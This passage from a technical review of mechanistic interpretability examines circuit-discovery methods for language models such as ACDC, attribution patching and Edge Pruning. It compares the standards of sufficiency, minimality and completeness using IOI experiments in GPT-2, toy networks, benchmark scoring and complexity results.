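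- e₁ runs from the token input to the first MLP.
- e₂ runs from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), which determines what the head copies.
- e₃ runs from head 10.7 to the output.

The model chose the right name 86.7% of the time with every edge outside this chain set to zero. The researchers also removed every combination of the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

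| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100.0% |
| e₁ | 99.9% |
| e₂ | 99.9% |
| e₃ | 99.8% |
| e₂ and e₃ | 31.6% |
| e₁ and e₃ | 31.4% |
| e₁ and e₂ | 31.3% |
| all three | 31.2% |

Suppose we count the behaviour as surviving when accuracy is at least 80%. None of the three edges is then strongly relevant, because the behaviour survives the removal of any one. Each is weakly relevant, because removing it stops the behaviour once another is gone. Each pair is a minimal blocking set. The three edges together are a minimal sufficient set, because they form a chain and removing any one disconnects the input from the output.

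Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no component is indispensable is true of each edge separately, but not of the three together. If adding edges never does harm, every working circuit must include at least one edge from each of these blocking pairs, and therefore at least two of the three edges. Any two working circuits would then have at least one of these edges in common. The search results are consistent with this. When Chen and colleagues barred all three edges, they found no circuit for the full task with accuracy above 80%, and when they deleted the edges from circuits found earlier, average accuracy fell to 52.3%.

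Some of the table's results are hard to explain. If the edges mattered only as a chain, cutting any one would disable the chain, and cutting a second would have no further effect. The edges e₁ and e₃ could have additional roles, because the first MLP feeds many components and head 10.7 also feeds later ones. But e₂ affects only what head 10.7 copies. Surprisingly, removing e₂ and e₃ does as much damage as removing all three, even though it leaves every other head's connections in place. An independent replication would be useful.

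### Are the circuits independent?

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from backup heads and the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate after an ablation. They describe their circuits as alternatives that are already active in the normal model and that each support the task independently, but the removal results do not fit this description well.

Removing the 1,158-edge circuit from the full model reduces accuracy to 46.2%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remain. If the other circuit were an independent alternative, it should have preserved the behaviour. Removing the 1,289-edge circuit has almost the same effect, reducing accuracy to 45.8%.

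One possible reason is that the 96 shared edges include some that both circuits need. The circuits would then resemble {S, A} and {S, B}, which look like alternatives but both fail without S. This is plausible because all 20 circuits in the repeated search contained the three-edge core.

The other possibility is that the remaining 1,193 edges could still do the task by themselves, but other edges in the model interfere. Chen and colleagues' results show that such interference occurs. The IOI prompts come in two equally common types, depending on which name comes first. For each type separately, the researchers found sparse circuits that performed well without any of the three core edges. But the whole model without those edges scores 31.2% on the two types combined, so it cannot score above 62.4% on either. So for both types, a small circuit does better than the larger network that contains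 it.

This also weakens the argument that every working circuit needs two of the core edges, because that argument assumed extra edges do no harm. A direct test would be to run each large circuit without the 96 shared edges. If accuracy collapsed, the circuits would share a bottleneck, but if it stayed high, the rest of the model must be interfering.

The search is also biased against independent circuits. It scores a circuit higher if the rest of the model fails without it, a property Chen and colleagues call completeness. In this report's terms, it looks for sufficient sets that are also blocking sets. If a model had two fully separate routes, removing one would leave the other working, so the search would penalise both. The results show that many different sets of edges can perform IOI, but they don't establish whether GPT-2 has separate routes for it.

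### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. It has four steps:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to each of the model's scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Round every score to a limited number of values, q. With D scores across all the test prompts, there are at most q^D possible patterns of results.
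3. Count the circuits of a given size. If there are more circuits than patterns, at least two circuits must produce the same pattern.
4. If the model prefers its answers by a wide enough margin, the small differences hidden by rounding cannot change them, so both circuits give the same answers.

With a stronger counting condition, the argument also guarantees a matching pair with little overlap. It is called a subset-sum argument because it concerns different subsets of numbers with nearly equal sums.

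The proof guarantees a match on only a limited number of prompts, even though the number of possible circuits is huge. It counts one edge for each head and MLP, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small, and there are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ ways to choose half of them. If each prompt has one score with 100 possible values, that guarantees a match on 22 prompts, but not on 23. With all 32,491 edges and circuits of 1,000 edges, the limit rises to about 970 prompts. Matches may well exist on larger sets of prompts, but the proof doesn't guarantee them.

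It also doesn't show that matching circuits are faithful to the full model. Two circuits that produce the same pattern could both be wrong, and Chen and colleagues assume that the matching circuits stay close to the full model instead of deriving it. The assumption that contributions add up is also doubtful, since it describes small changes to the intact model and these circuits remove about 96% of the edges. The case for multiple circuits therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

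### Different edges, same computation

Many circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined this with a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time. The study used rare words in some prompts and common words in others, and ran ACDC three times for each condition on five Pythia models.

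The circuits varied even under the same conditions. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a given word frequency. But these circuits were equally good at the task. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another run was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own prompts.

The circuits also shared a substantial core, if edges found in most of them count as shared. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions (four frequency ranges and a mixture) recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. A disproportionate number of the edges common to all five conditions came from heads already known to carry out copying. Most of the edges found in only one condition did not reappear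 when the researchers repeated the search. Adding these single-condition edges to the core helped with rare and common words almost equally, so they were not specialised for either.

This suggests one mechanism with many interchangeable connections. A pruning algorithm has to keep some of these connections, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests found a difference in six models where direct ablation had confirmed that copying and recall used different components.

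Other evidence in the paper is less decisive. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state for a prompt from one frequency range with its state for a prompt from another, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But late in the network, the state already contains the answer, so two different mechanisms would pass this test if they recorded the answer in the same format. ACDC also does nothing to avoid edges it has used before, so the study provides little evidence about alternatives that a deliberate search might find.

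The same limitation applies to the most stable result. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports that three searches with different random seeds and training examples found nearly the same circuit, sharing 80% to 100% of their combined edges. This shows that the method is consistent, but it could still be returning the same one of several possible circuits each time. The paper also reports a failed attempt to find a replacement circuit, which is better evidence against alternatives, despite the limits of that test.

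Chen and colleagues' findings for IOI are also compatible with a shared mechanism. They counted only edges common to all 20 circuits, and these 11 edges still performed the task with over 90% accuracy.

### Does the search find circuits or build them?

A circuit that works alone may not be one that the model uses. Chen and colleagues mostly set the excluded edges to zero, which can put the remaining components in states that never occur normally. Their comparison suggests that this makes the circuits look more varied. They ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI, changing only the order in which it examined the heads in each layer. With resampling, 29% of the edges found across all runs appeared in every circuit, compared with only 4% with zero ablation, although the zero-ablation circuits were also six times larger.

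Chen and colleagues also found dissimilar circuits with Edge Pruning, which replaces excluded edges with values from other inputs, so zero ablation is not the whole explanation. The least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their edges when circuits only had to prefer the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The number of alternatives thus depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce, just as additional interventions reduced the candidates in the two-copy network.

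The more serious worry is that the search itself creates a working route. Choosing which of 32,491 edges to keep based on task performance is a kind of training. The three-edge chain may be an example. Wang and colleagues identified head 10.7 as one of the two heads that push against the right name in the normal model. But in the chain, this head is the only component that writes to the output, and the right name usually scores higher.

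This may work because the chain supplies only the information that head 10.7 copies, and nothing to the inputs that determine where it attends. Without a signal there, the head should spread its attention evenly across tokens. If it still lowers the score of every name it attends to, it will lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. "Mary" then scores higher without any component having to identify it as the right answer. This explanation still needs testing, for example by measuring the head's attention when only the chain is active. If it is correct, the ablation causes a head that normally works against the right answer to produce it.

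Networks with random weights offer a more general test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying each interpretability method to randomised copies of a network, and trusting a result only if it is stronger in the trained network than in the copies. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

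The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on randomised copies of BERT, so beating chance was not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

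There is little evidence about circuits from untrained networks. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, but those networks already had the behaviour, so the result does not show that a search can create a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, which rules out luck but not the effect of optimisation. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used untrained language models as a control for finding individual features, such as groups of related words, rather than circuits. Its method found none of 175 features in two of the models and 11 in the third. This is reassuring about the method, but the method involves no training, so it is much less able to create the features it is meant to find.

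The most informative experiment would be to run Chen and colleagues' search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If it found circuits that solved IOI, then high accuracy in a trained model would not show that the model uses the circuit. Researchers can also compare a circuit's internal states with those of the intact model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* made this comparison for its copying circuits and found a median similarity of at least 0.93, on a scale where 1 means the states have the same geometry, so those circuits probably reflect what the model normally does. The same comparison for the IOI circuits would help show how many of them the model uses.

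## Which standard do circuit-discovery methods aim for and reach?

Most published circuits come from search algorithms, so what a circuit includes depends largely on the algorithm's rule for keeping edges. None of the common algorithms was designed to find every relevant component. They delete edges one at a time, rank them all at once by gradients, or tune them together as a mask.

A behaviour with two interchangeable copies shows what they find instead. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a separate study from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, built a tiny transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. Call the heads A and B. In one version, a final step combines them by OR:

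output = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B))

The output is 1 if at least one head is on and 0 if both are ablated to zero.

### Greedy removal

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge it does the following:

1. It replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted input.
2. It measures how much this increases the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's.
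3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge.

In the running example, the behaviour needs S and at least one of A and B. If ACDC tests B first, the output stays at 1 because A is still on, so ACDC removes B. When it then tests A, the output falls to 0, so it keeps A. If it tests A first, it keeps B instead. The result is either {S, A} or {S, B}.

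The published version of ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. If two heads in the same layer were identical, it would therefore discard the higher-numbered one, even though the numbering is arbitrary. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the order changed the results in one of its experiments.

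ACDC thus aims for a minimal sufficient set, and in these toy models it finds one. In a real model, it doesn't guarantee even sufficiency, because τ limits how much each removal can add to the divergence but not the total. If 30,000 removals each add 0.0001, together they add 3. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the finished circuit is sufficient.

The paper's best-known result is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had identified all 68. This is good evidence that ACDC keeps few irrelevant edges, but the result doesn't show how many relevant ones ACDC leaves out.

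### Gradient scores

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with edge attribution patching, or EAP, which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward runs and one backward pass. The score of an edge is

| (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e |

where e_clean and e_corr are the edge's values on the normal and corrupted inputs, and L is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the rate at which L changes as the edge's value starts to move. Multiplying it by the full distance estimates the effect of ablation, as if L changed along a straight line. EAP then keeps the k edges with the highest scores.

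In the OR network, A + B is 2, and a small change to either head leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are zero, so EAP keeps neither head. A more accurate estimate would not help, because the true effect of ablating one head is also zero. In the running example, only S gets a score above zero. EAP therefore aims for strongly relevant components, but {S} alone is not sufficient. Leave-one-out feature selection fails the same way when it discards both X₂ and X₄.

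The estimates can also be poor. On a Python docstring completion task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the edges' measured effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched hand-built circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But a method can identify known edges without producing a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and normal inputs. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits retained 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size retained 2% to 15%. One reason is that ranking edges independently can select pieces that don't connect.

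In principle, averaging gradients should help with redundancy. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the output responds during the first half of the change and is flat during the second, so each head gets a score of one half. The IOI backup heads are harder to detect because they do little until the Name Movers fail. Gong and colleagues found that EAP-IG ranked a random backup head above a random non-backup head only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another gradient method reached 94% when they computed its scores both with and without the Name Movers and ranked heads by the change. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from measuring only the intact model rather than from using gradients.

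### Learned masks

Edge Pruning, introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1. The next component receives a mixture of the edge's normal value, weighted by z, and its corrupted value, weighted by 1 − z. The method tunes all the z values together to keep the output close to the full model's while switching off a required share of the edges. It then rounds each z to 0 or 1, for example by keeping edges with z above 0.5.

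A simplified version of the method shows what happens to two copies. In the OR network, the output is correct as long as z_A + z_B is at least 1. Suppose z_A starts at 0.9 and z_B at 0.7. The pressure to remove edges lowers both at the same rate until their sum is about 1, which leaves them at about 0.6 and 0.4. Rounding then keeps A and drops B. If the starting values are swapped, it keeps B instead. The real method adds random noise that pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1, but when Chen and colleagues ran it on their OR network, it also kept one head, and the starting values determined which.

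The pruning method of Gao and colleagues explicitly aims for a minimal sufficient set. It minimises the task error plus a penalty proportional to the number of units kept. Keeping a second copy of a component increases the penalty without reducing the error, so the smallest sufficient set scores best, although the search may not find it.

Combining methods can make omissions worse. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) does the same with Edge Pruning as the second step. This saves computation, but if the first step removes every edge with a score near zero, both copies are gone before the second step begins. The hybrid paper also warns that too strict a cutoff can remove heads that work together but have weak individual scores, such as the S-Inhibition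 Heads in IOI.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In their usual form, all these methods use noising, which puts corrupted values into a normal run. Chen and colleagues ask what would change with denoising, which puts normal values into a corrupted run. Their answer depends on how a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table gives the output for two inputs with a value of 1 each.

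| Gate | Normal run | One input noised | Corrupted run | One input denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one input changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate, so it reveals all the inputs of the first two. Denoising one input changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by running all three methods on their small networks with both noising and denoising. Every method found both inputs of the ADDER gate, but results differed for the other gates.

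| Method | OR, noising | OR, denoising | AND, noising | AND, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one, by search order | both | both | one, by search order |
| EAP | neither | both | both | neither |
| Edge Pruning | one, by starting values | both | both | one, by starting values |

When extra components do no harm, greedy noising finds a minimal sufficient set, while greedy denoising finds a minimal blocking set rather than every relevant component. The denoising search starts with everything corrupted and restores components one by one. If restoring a component brings the behaviour back, the search corrupts it again and includes it in the circuit. Otherwise, it leaves the component restored and excludes it. The running example has two minimal blocking sets, and the order of restoration determines which one the search finds. If it restores S first, nothing changes, and then restoring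 either A or B brings the behaviour back, so the result is {A, B}. If it restores A and B first, the result is {S}.

### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues propose doing both at once. In simplified notation, their objective is to choose a circuit C that minimises

D(normal model, C normal and the rest corrupted) + D(corrupted model, C corrupted and the rest normal),

subject to a limit on the number of edges. D is a distance between outputs, such as KL divergence. The first term is small if C is sufficient. The second is small if corrupting C is enough to remove the behaviour, which makes C a blocking set.

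This works for an OR gate on its own. One head is sufficient, but only both together form a blocking set, so the circuit has to include both. It fails in the running example, where {S, A} is sufficient and is also a blocking set because it contains S. Since {S, A} satisfies both terms and is smaller than {S, A, B}, the limit on edges favours leaving B out. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that each gate is connected directly to the output. The problem also disappears if S affects the output only through A and B and the experimenter restores recorded values. In that case, B's normal value was recorded while S was working, so restoring B alone brings the behaviour back, and {S, A} no longer blocks it.

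They tested the combined objective in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit, and the difference was largest for EAP. But the second term of the objective optimises for this damage, so the result is weak evidence that combined circuits include more of the relevant components.

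The reduction in variation between runs is more informative. For each method, Chen and colleagues produced 30 circuits using different random seeds and, for each pair of circuits, counted the edges that appeared in only one. The table shows how much the combined objective lowered the average count for circuits with 1,000 edges.

| Method | IOI | Greater-Than | Grammar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
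| EAP | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Edge Pruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

The pattern fits the theory, since ACDC and Edge Pruning choose one copy more or less arbitrarily and so can improve the most by keeping both. But the gains are modest, given that two circuits of this size can differ by up to 2,000 edges.

Faithfulness improved for EAP but hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better than existing ones. However, faithfulness would not improve if a circuit gained only backups, because they duplicate what the circuit already does.

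They also use the two searches to classify edges. Edges found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. This is not quite consistent with their own analysis, because with ACDC, noising finds one copy in an OR gate and denoising finds both, so the copy found by both searches would count as an ADDER edge. Still, in the IOI circuit, edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect repeated sequences, while edges into an AND gate came from heads with different functions. Because the classification did not use the heads' functions, this pattern independently supports reading OR gates as sets of backups.

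### Removing the whole circuit

The completeness score that Chen and colleagues use has become common. It measures whether the behaviour disappears when the entire circuit is removed from the model. The original test by Wang and colleagues compares the circuit and the model after removing the same part K from both. Chen and colleagues prefer their score because there are too many choices of K to try them all, and a small sample may be unreliable.

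The running example shows what the simpler score misses.

| Circuit | Behaviour with the circuit alone | Behaviour after removing the circuit | Largest difference in the partial-removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S} | absent | absent | 1 |
| {A, B} | absent | absent | 1 |
| {S, A} | present | absent | 1 (K = {A}) |
| {S, A, B} | present | absent | 0 |

All four circuits pass the whole-removal test because they are all blocking sets, although two of them, {S} and {A, B}, cannot produce the behaviour. Adding a faithfulness test rules out those two, but only the partial-removal test rules out {S, A} and so shows that it leaves out B.

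Gong and colleagues use a targeted version of the partial test. They remove the three Name Movers from both the circuit and the model and compare how much each loses. A circuit completed with the heads their method selected had a smaller gap (0.24) than the documented IOI circuit with its known backups (0.30). But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the Name Movers' removal gave an even smaller gap (0.18), although the effects of removing those heads were much less similar to the effects of removing the known backups. A circuit can therefore score well on a single partial test by including influential heads that are not the backups.

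### When component size changes the verdict

Even the original criteria can give odd results when researchers change the size of the components. Niels and Iván's post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a network in which component A does the task and two others, −1 and +1, always cancel each other out, so removing only one of them makes the answer wrong.

| Components | Circuit | Does it pass the minimality test? |
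|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 | {A, −1, +1} | yes, because removing any one component stops the behaviour |
| A and O, where O combines −1 and +1 | {A, O} | no, because removing O never changes the result |

Both circuits contain the whole network, but dividing O into two parts turns an irrelevant component into two strongly relevant ones.

Niels and Iván also describe a version with a separate component that adds −1 and +1 before their sum reaches the output. They argue that this component fails the minimality test because removing it from the full circuit makes no difference. But Wang and colleagues' test allows removing other components first. If −1 is removed first, removing the summing component also blocks +1 and restores the right answer, so the summing component passes.

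Their example also shows that a circuit can be "incomplete" without missing anything, since {A, +1} fails the completeness test but passes once +1 is removed. They suggest testing groups of components for minimality as well as single components, which would show that −1 and +1 can be removed together. In the running example, however, a group test that required only the behaviour to survive would also allow B to be removed. Whether that is acceptable depends on which standard the circuit is supposed to meet.

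### What benchmarks reward

Researchers often choose a method by its benchmark results, so the benchmarks' scoring rules matter too. The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues computes two scores from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 (lower is better). CPR rewards circuits for outperforming the model, for example by leaving out heads that oppose the right answer, while CMD penalises any departure from the model.

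Neither MIB score rewards finding the backup component B. Suppose one method ranks the components of the running example S, A, B, D and another ranks them S, A, D, B. For both methods, circuits of zero to four components have faithfulness 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the scores are identical even though the second method ranks the irrelevant component D above B. MIB therefore rewards methods for reaching a sufficient set with few components.

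*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of component, called features. These are patterns of activation that a second network learns to extract, and they are used because they are often easier to interpret than neurons. The method selects features by their estimated individual effects. The circuit is then tested for faithfulness and for how much of the behaviour the rest of the model retains without it. A good circuit is highly faithful and leaves the rest of the model with little of the behaviour, so it is both sufficient and a blocking set, and {S, A} meets this standard too.

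### Newer methods with other aims

Some recent methods state their standard more explicitly. IBCircuit, by Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, borrows the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict a target. Applied to circuits, the objective is to minimise

−I(Y; C) + β · I(G; C),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Y is the model's output, C the circuit, G the whole model and β the strength of compression. The first term rewards circuits that are informative about the output, and the second penalises any information they take from the model. In practice, the method mixes noise into every component's output, learns how much noise each can tolerate and keeps those that need the least. This removes the need to design corrupted prompts for the search.

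Bian and colleagues describe an ideal minimal circuit as one without irrelevant or redundant components. Their method, IBCircuit, aims for a minimal sufficient set, as does the method of Hadad and colleagues, which adds formal guarantees. On IOI, IBCircuit reached a higher logit difference than other methods when circuits had few heads, but on Greater-Than it did worse than ACDC when circuits were small. IBCircuit's final step keeps a chosen number of components, so the resulting circuit is not necessarily sufficient or minimal.

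*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, aims for circuits that are sufficient on their own and necessary for the model's behaviour. If "necessary" means that the behaviour stops when the whole circuit is removed, the target is again a set that is both sufficient and blocking, such as {S, A}. The method keeps every edge whose marginal contribution exceeds a single threshold. It also uses a statistical test to limit the risk of including edges by chance, which guards against including D but not against omitting B.

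Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning, by Tsui and colleagues, looks for the whole family of minimal sufficient sets. A program proposes a group of circuits, tests each for sufficiency and learns from the results. Tsui and colleagues reward each circuit for what the group would lose without it. Rewarding every success would encourage needlessly large circuits, and adding a penalty for size would make the program return only the smallest circuit.

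In the running example, suppose the program proposes {S, A}, {S, B} and {S, A, B}. If extra components never do harm, the success of {S, A} shows that all four sets containing it are sufficient, and the success of {S, B} does the same for its four. The two sets that contain both A and B are counted twice, so the proposals together account for all six sufficient sets. Removing either {S, A} or {S, B} would lose two of the six, but removing {S, A, B} would lose none, so that proposal gets no credit. The actual method gives the sets different weights, but the principle is the same.

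On logic puzzles with about 18 known minimal solutions each, the method found 67% of the solutions, compared with 24% for the best alternatives. In Qwen3-1.7B, it found an average of 8.9 circuits per exam subject, while ACDC found one. Removing any single component from any of the method's circuits made that circuit fail the sufficiency test, so these circuits are at least locally minimal.

But these circuits were sufficient only for the prompts used to find them. To pass the test, a circuit had to score at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the model with everything ablated. On new questions from the same subjects, these circuits averaged 0.38 and ACDC's averaged 0.42. No other method exceeded 0.15.

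If adding components never breaks a circuit, the complete family of minimal sufficient circuits also determines the all-relevant set and the minimal blocking sets, which are the other two standards. But a search cannot prove that every circuit has been found, and adding components often broke the circuits in Qwen3. The union of the circuits found is therefore best read as a partial list of relevant components.

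Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, comes closest to aiming directly for the all-relevant set, but its results depend on which part the analyst removes first. An analyst who starts with ACDC's circuit {S, A} will find B by removing A alone, but not by removing S or the whole circuit.

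## What does it cost to establish that a circuit is sufficient, minimal or complete?

Establishing a claim about a circuit takes computation and evidence. Researchers would need computation to choose which of the many subsets of components to test even if every test gave an exact answer. Each test also uses a limited number of prompts, and researchers need enough of them to rule out luck. Testing whether a given circuit is sufficient takes little computation or evidence, but showing that nothing smaller works, or that nothing relevant is missing, can take far more.

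### Which circuits can a computer find?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find different kinds of circuit as networks grow. They use multilayer perceptrons, the type of network in a transformer's MLP blocks, and treat every neuron as a component. A *local* circuit must match the model on one given input, and a *global* circuit must match it on every possible input.

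Complexity classes group problems by how hard they are in the worst case. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a "no" answer instead. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed solution is hard.

| Query | Question | Local | Global |
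|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Can at most u neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of limited size | Is there one with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Which circuit is one? | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | Which working circuit has at least one known breaking point? | quick | open |
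| Circuit ablation | Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Can at most k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. A "necessary circuit" has to share at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, but no single neuron has to appear in all of them. In the running example, {A, B} is a necessary circuit. If extra components never do harm, a necessary circuit is a blocking set.

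Most of these problems stay hard for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of guaranteed approximation for the smallest sufficient circuit. These are worst-case results, so the problems could be easier for trained networks, although they think the experimental evidence so far suggests they aren't. One practical option is to translate the NP-complete queries into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which can often handle large formulas.

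The quasi-minimal query is easy because a binary search answers it. The search puts the components in some order and removes the first half. If the behaviour survives, it removes more, and if not, it restores some. It stops when removing one more component would break the behaviour. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this takes at most eight tests. But the result may not be useful as an explanation. If the order in the running example is S, A, B, D, removing S alone breaks the behaviour, so the search returns the whole network with S as its breaking point.

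None of these queries tests whether a particular component v is relevant. Deciding that is NP-complete for a single input. If v is relevant, there is a set R of other components such that removing v as well as R changes the output. Two runs are enough to check a given R: one without R, and one without R and v. But finding R can be hard. Take any logical formula and build a network with one removable component per variable, where a variable is true if its component is kept and false if it is ablated. The rest of the network, which the experimenter leaves intact, outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true and v is present. Then v is relevant exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is the classic NP-complete problem.

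The corresponding question for input features is whether a feature belongs to at least one minimal explanation. Huang and colleagues relate this question to a logical abduction problem that is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general. The question is harder for features because checking even one explanation requires considering every value the remaining features could take.

The answer can also depend on the range of inputs considered. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which input variables a fixed system can do without. In one example, a digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion possible combinations of block values. The classifier's decision-tree structure allowed Simas to prove this without running every combination. For a system described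 only by a compact program, Simas proves that checking whether even one input variable can be dropped is coNP-complete.

### Why greedy removal stops early

Hadad and colleagues illustrate their four grades of minimality with the XOR network described earlier, whose output is x₂. Its components are v₁, which outputs x₂; v₂ and v₃, which each output x₁; v₄ and v₅, which each output x₁ ⊕ x₂; and v₆, which always outputs 0.

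| Highest grade reached | Example | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | all six components | v₆ can go without harm |
| Locally minimal | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | {v₂, v₄} | {v₁} is smaller, though not inside it |
| Cardinally minimal | {v₁} | |

The full network is a better example of a circuit that reaches only the first grade than the paper's own example, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. Removing any one of those five components breaks that circuit, so it is also locally minimal.

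Greedy removal, the approach behind ACDC, tests one component at a time. If it starts with v₆, it removes v₆ and then keeps the other five, because removing any one of them makes the output wrong. It never tests removing v₂ and v₃ together, so it ends with five components even though one would be sufficient.

A single pass doesn't even guarantee local minimality, since a component that was needed early on may become removable after later deletions. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating the pass until nothing changes does guarantee it. For 144 heads, one pass takes 144 tests, and repeating it can take up to 10,440.

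A single pass of greedy removal produces a subset-minimal circuit if the sufficiency test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Removing components then can't repair a broken circuit, so any component the pass keeps will still be needed after later deletions. Finding a minimal sufficient circuit of any size, an open problem in general, is therefore easy when the test is monotonic and quick to run.

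The result still may not be the smallest circuit, because the order of testing decides which minimal sufficient set is left. To find the smallest one, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the behaviour. They remove each component on its own from the full model, then each pair and each group of three, and record the blocking sets. A solver then finds the smallest set that shares a component with every recorded group. If the test is monotonic, no working circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the set works, it is a smallest circuit. In the running example, S is the only component whose removal alone breaks the behaviour, so the lower bound is one component. Removing A and B together also breaks it, so the solver proposes {S, A} or {S, B}, and both work.

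### What certification costs in practice

A circuit that matches the model on a few images can fail after a tiny change to one of them. Hadad and colleagues therefore compared two versions of greedy removal on small vision networks. One tested each candidate circuit on three images. The other used a verification program to prove that the circuit's score stayed close to the model's for every image within a small distance of those three. Both set the omitted components to zero.

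| Network's task | Components | Size and time, sampled test | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Size and time, certified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 in 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 in 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 in 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 in 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 in 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 in 17 min |
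| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 in 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 in 3 min |

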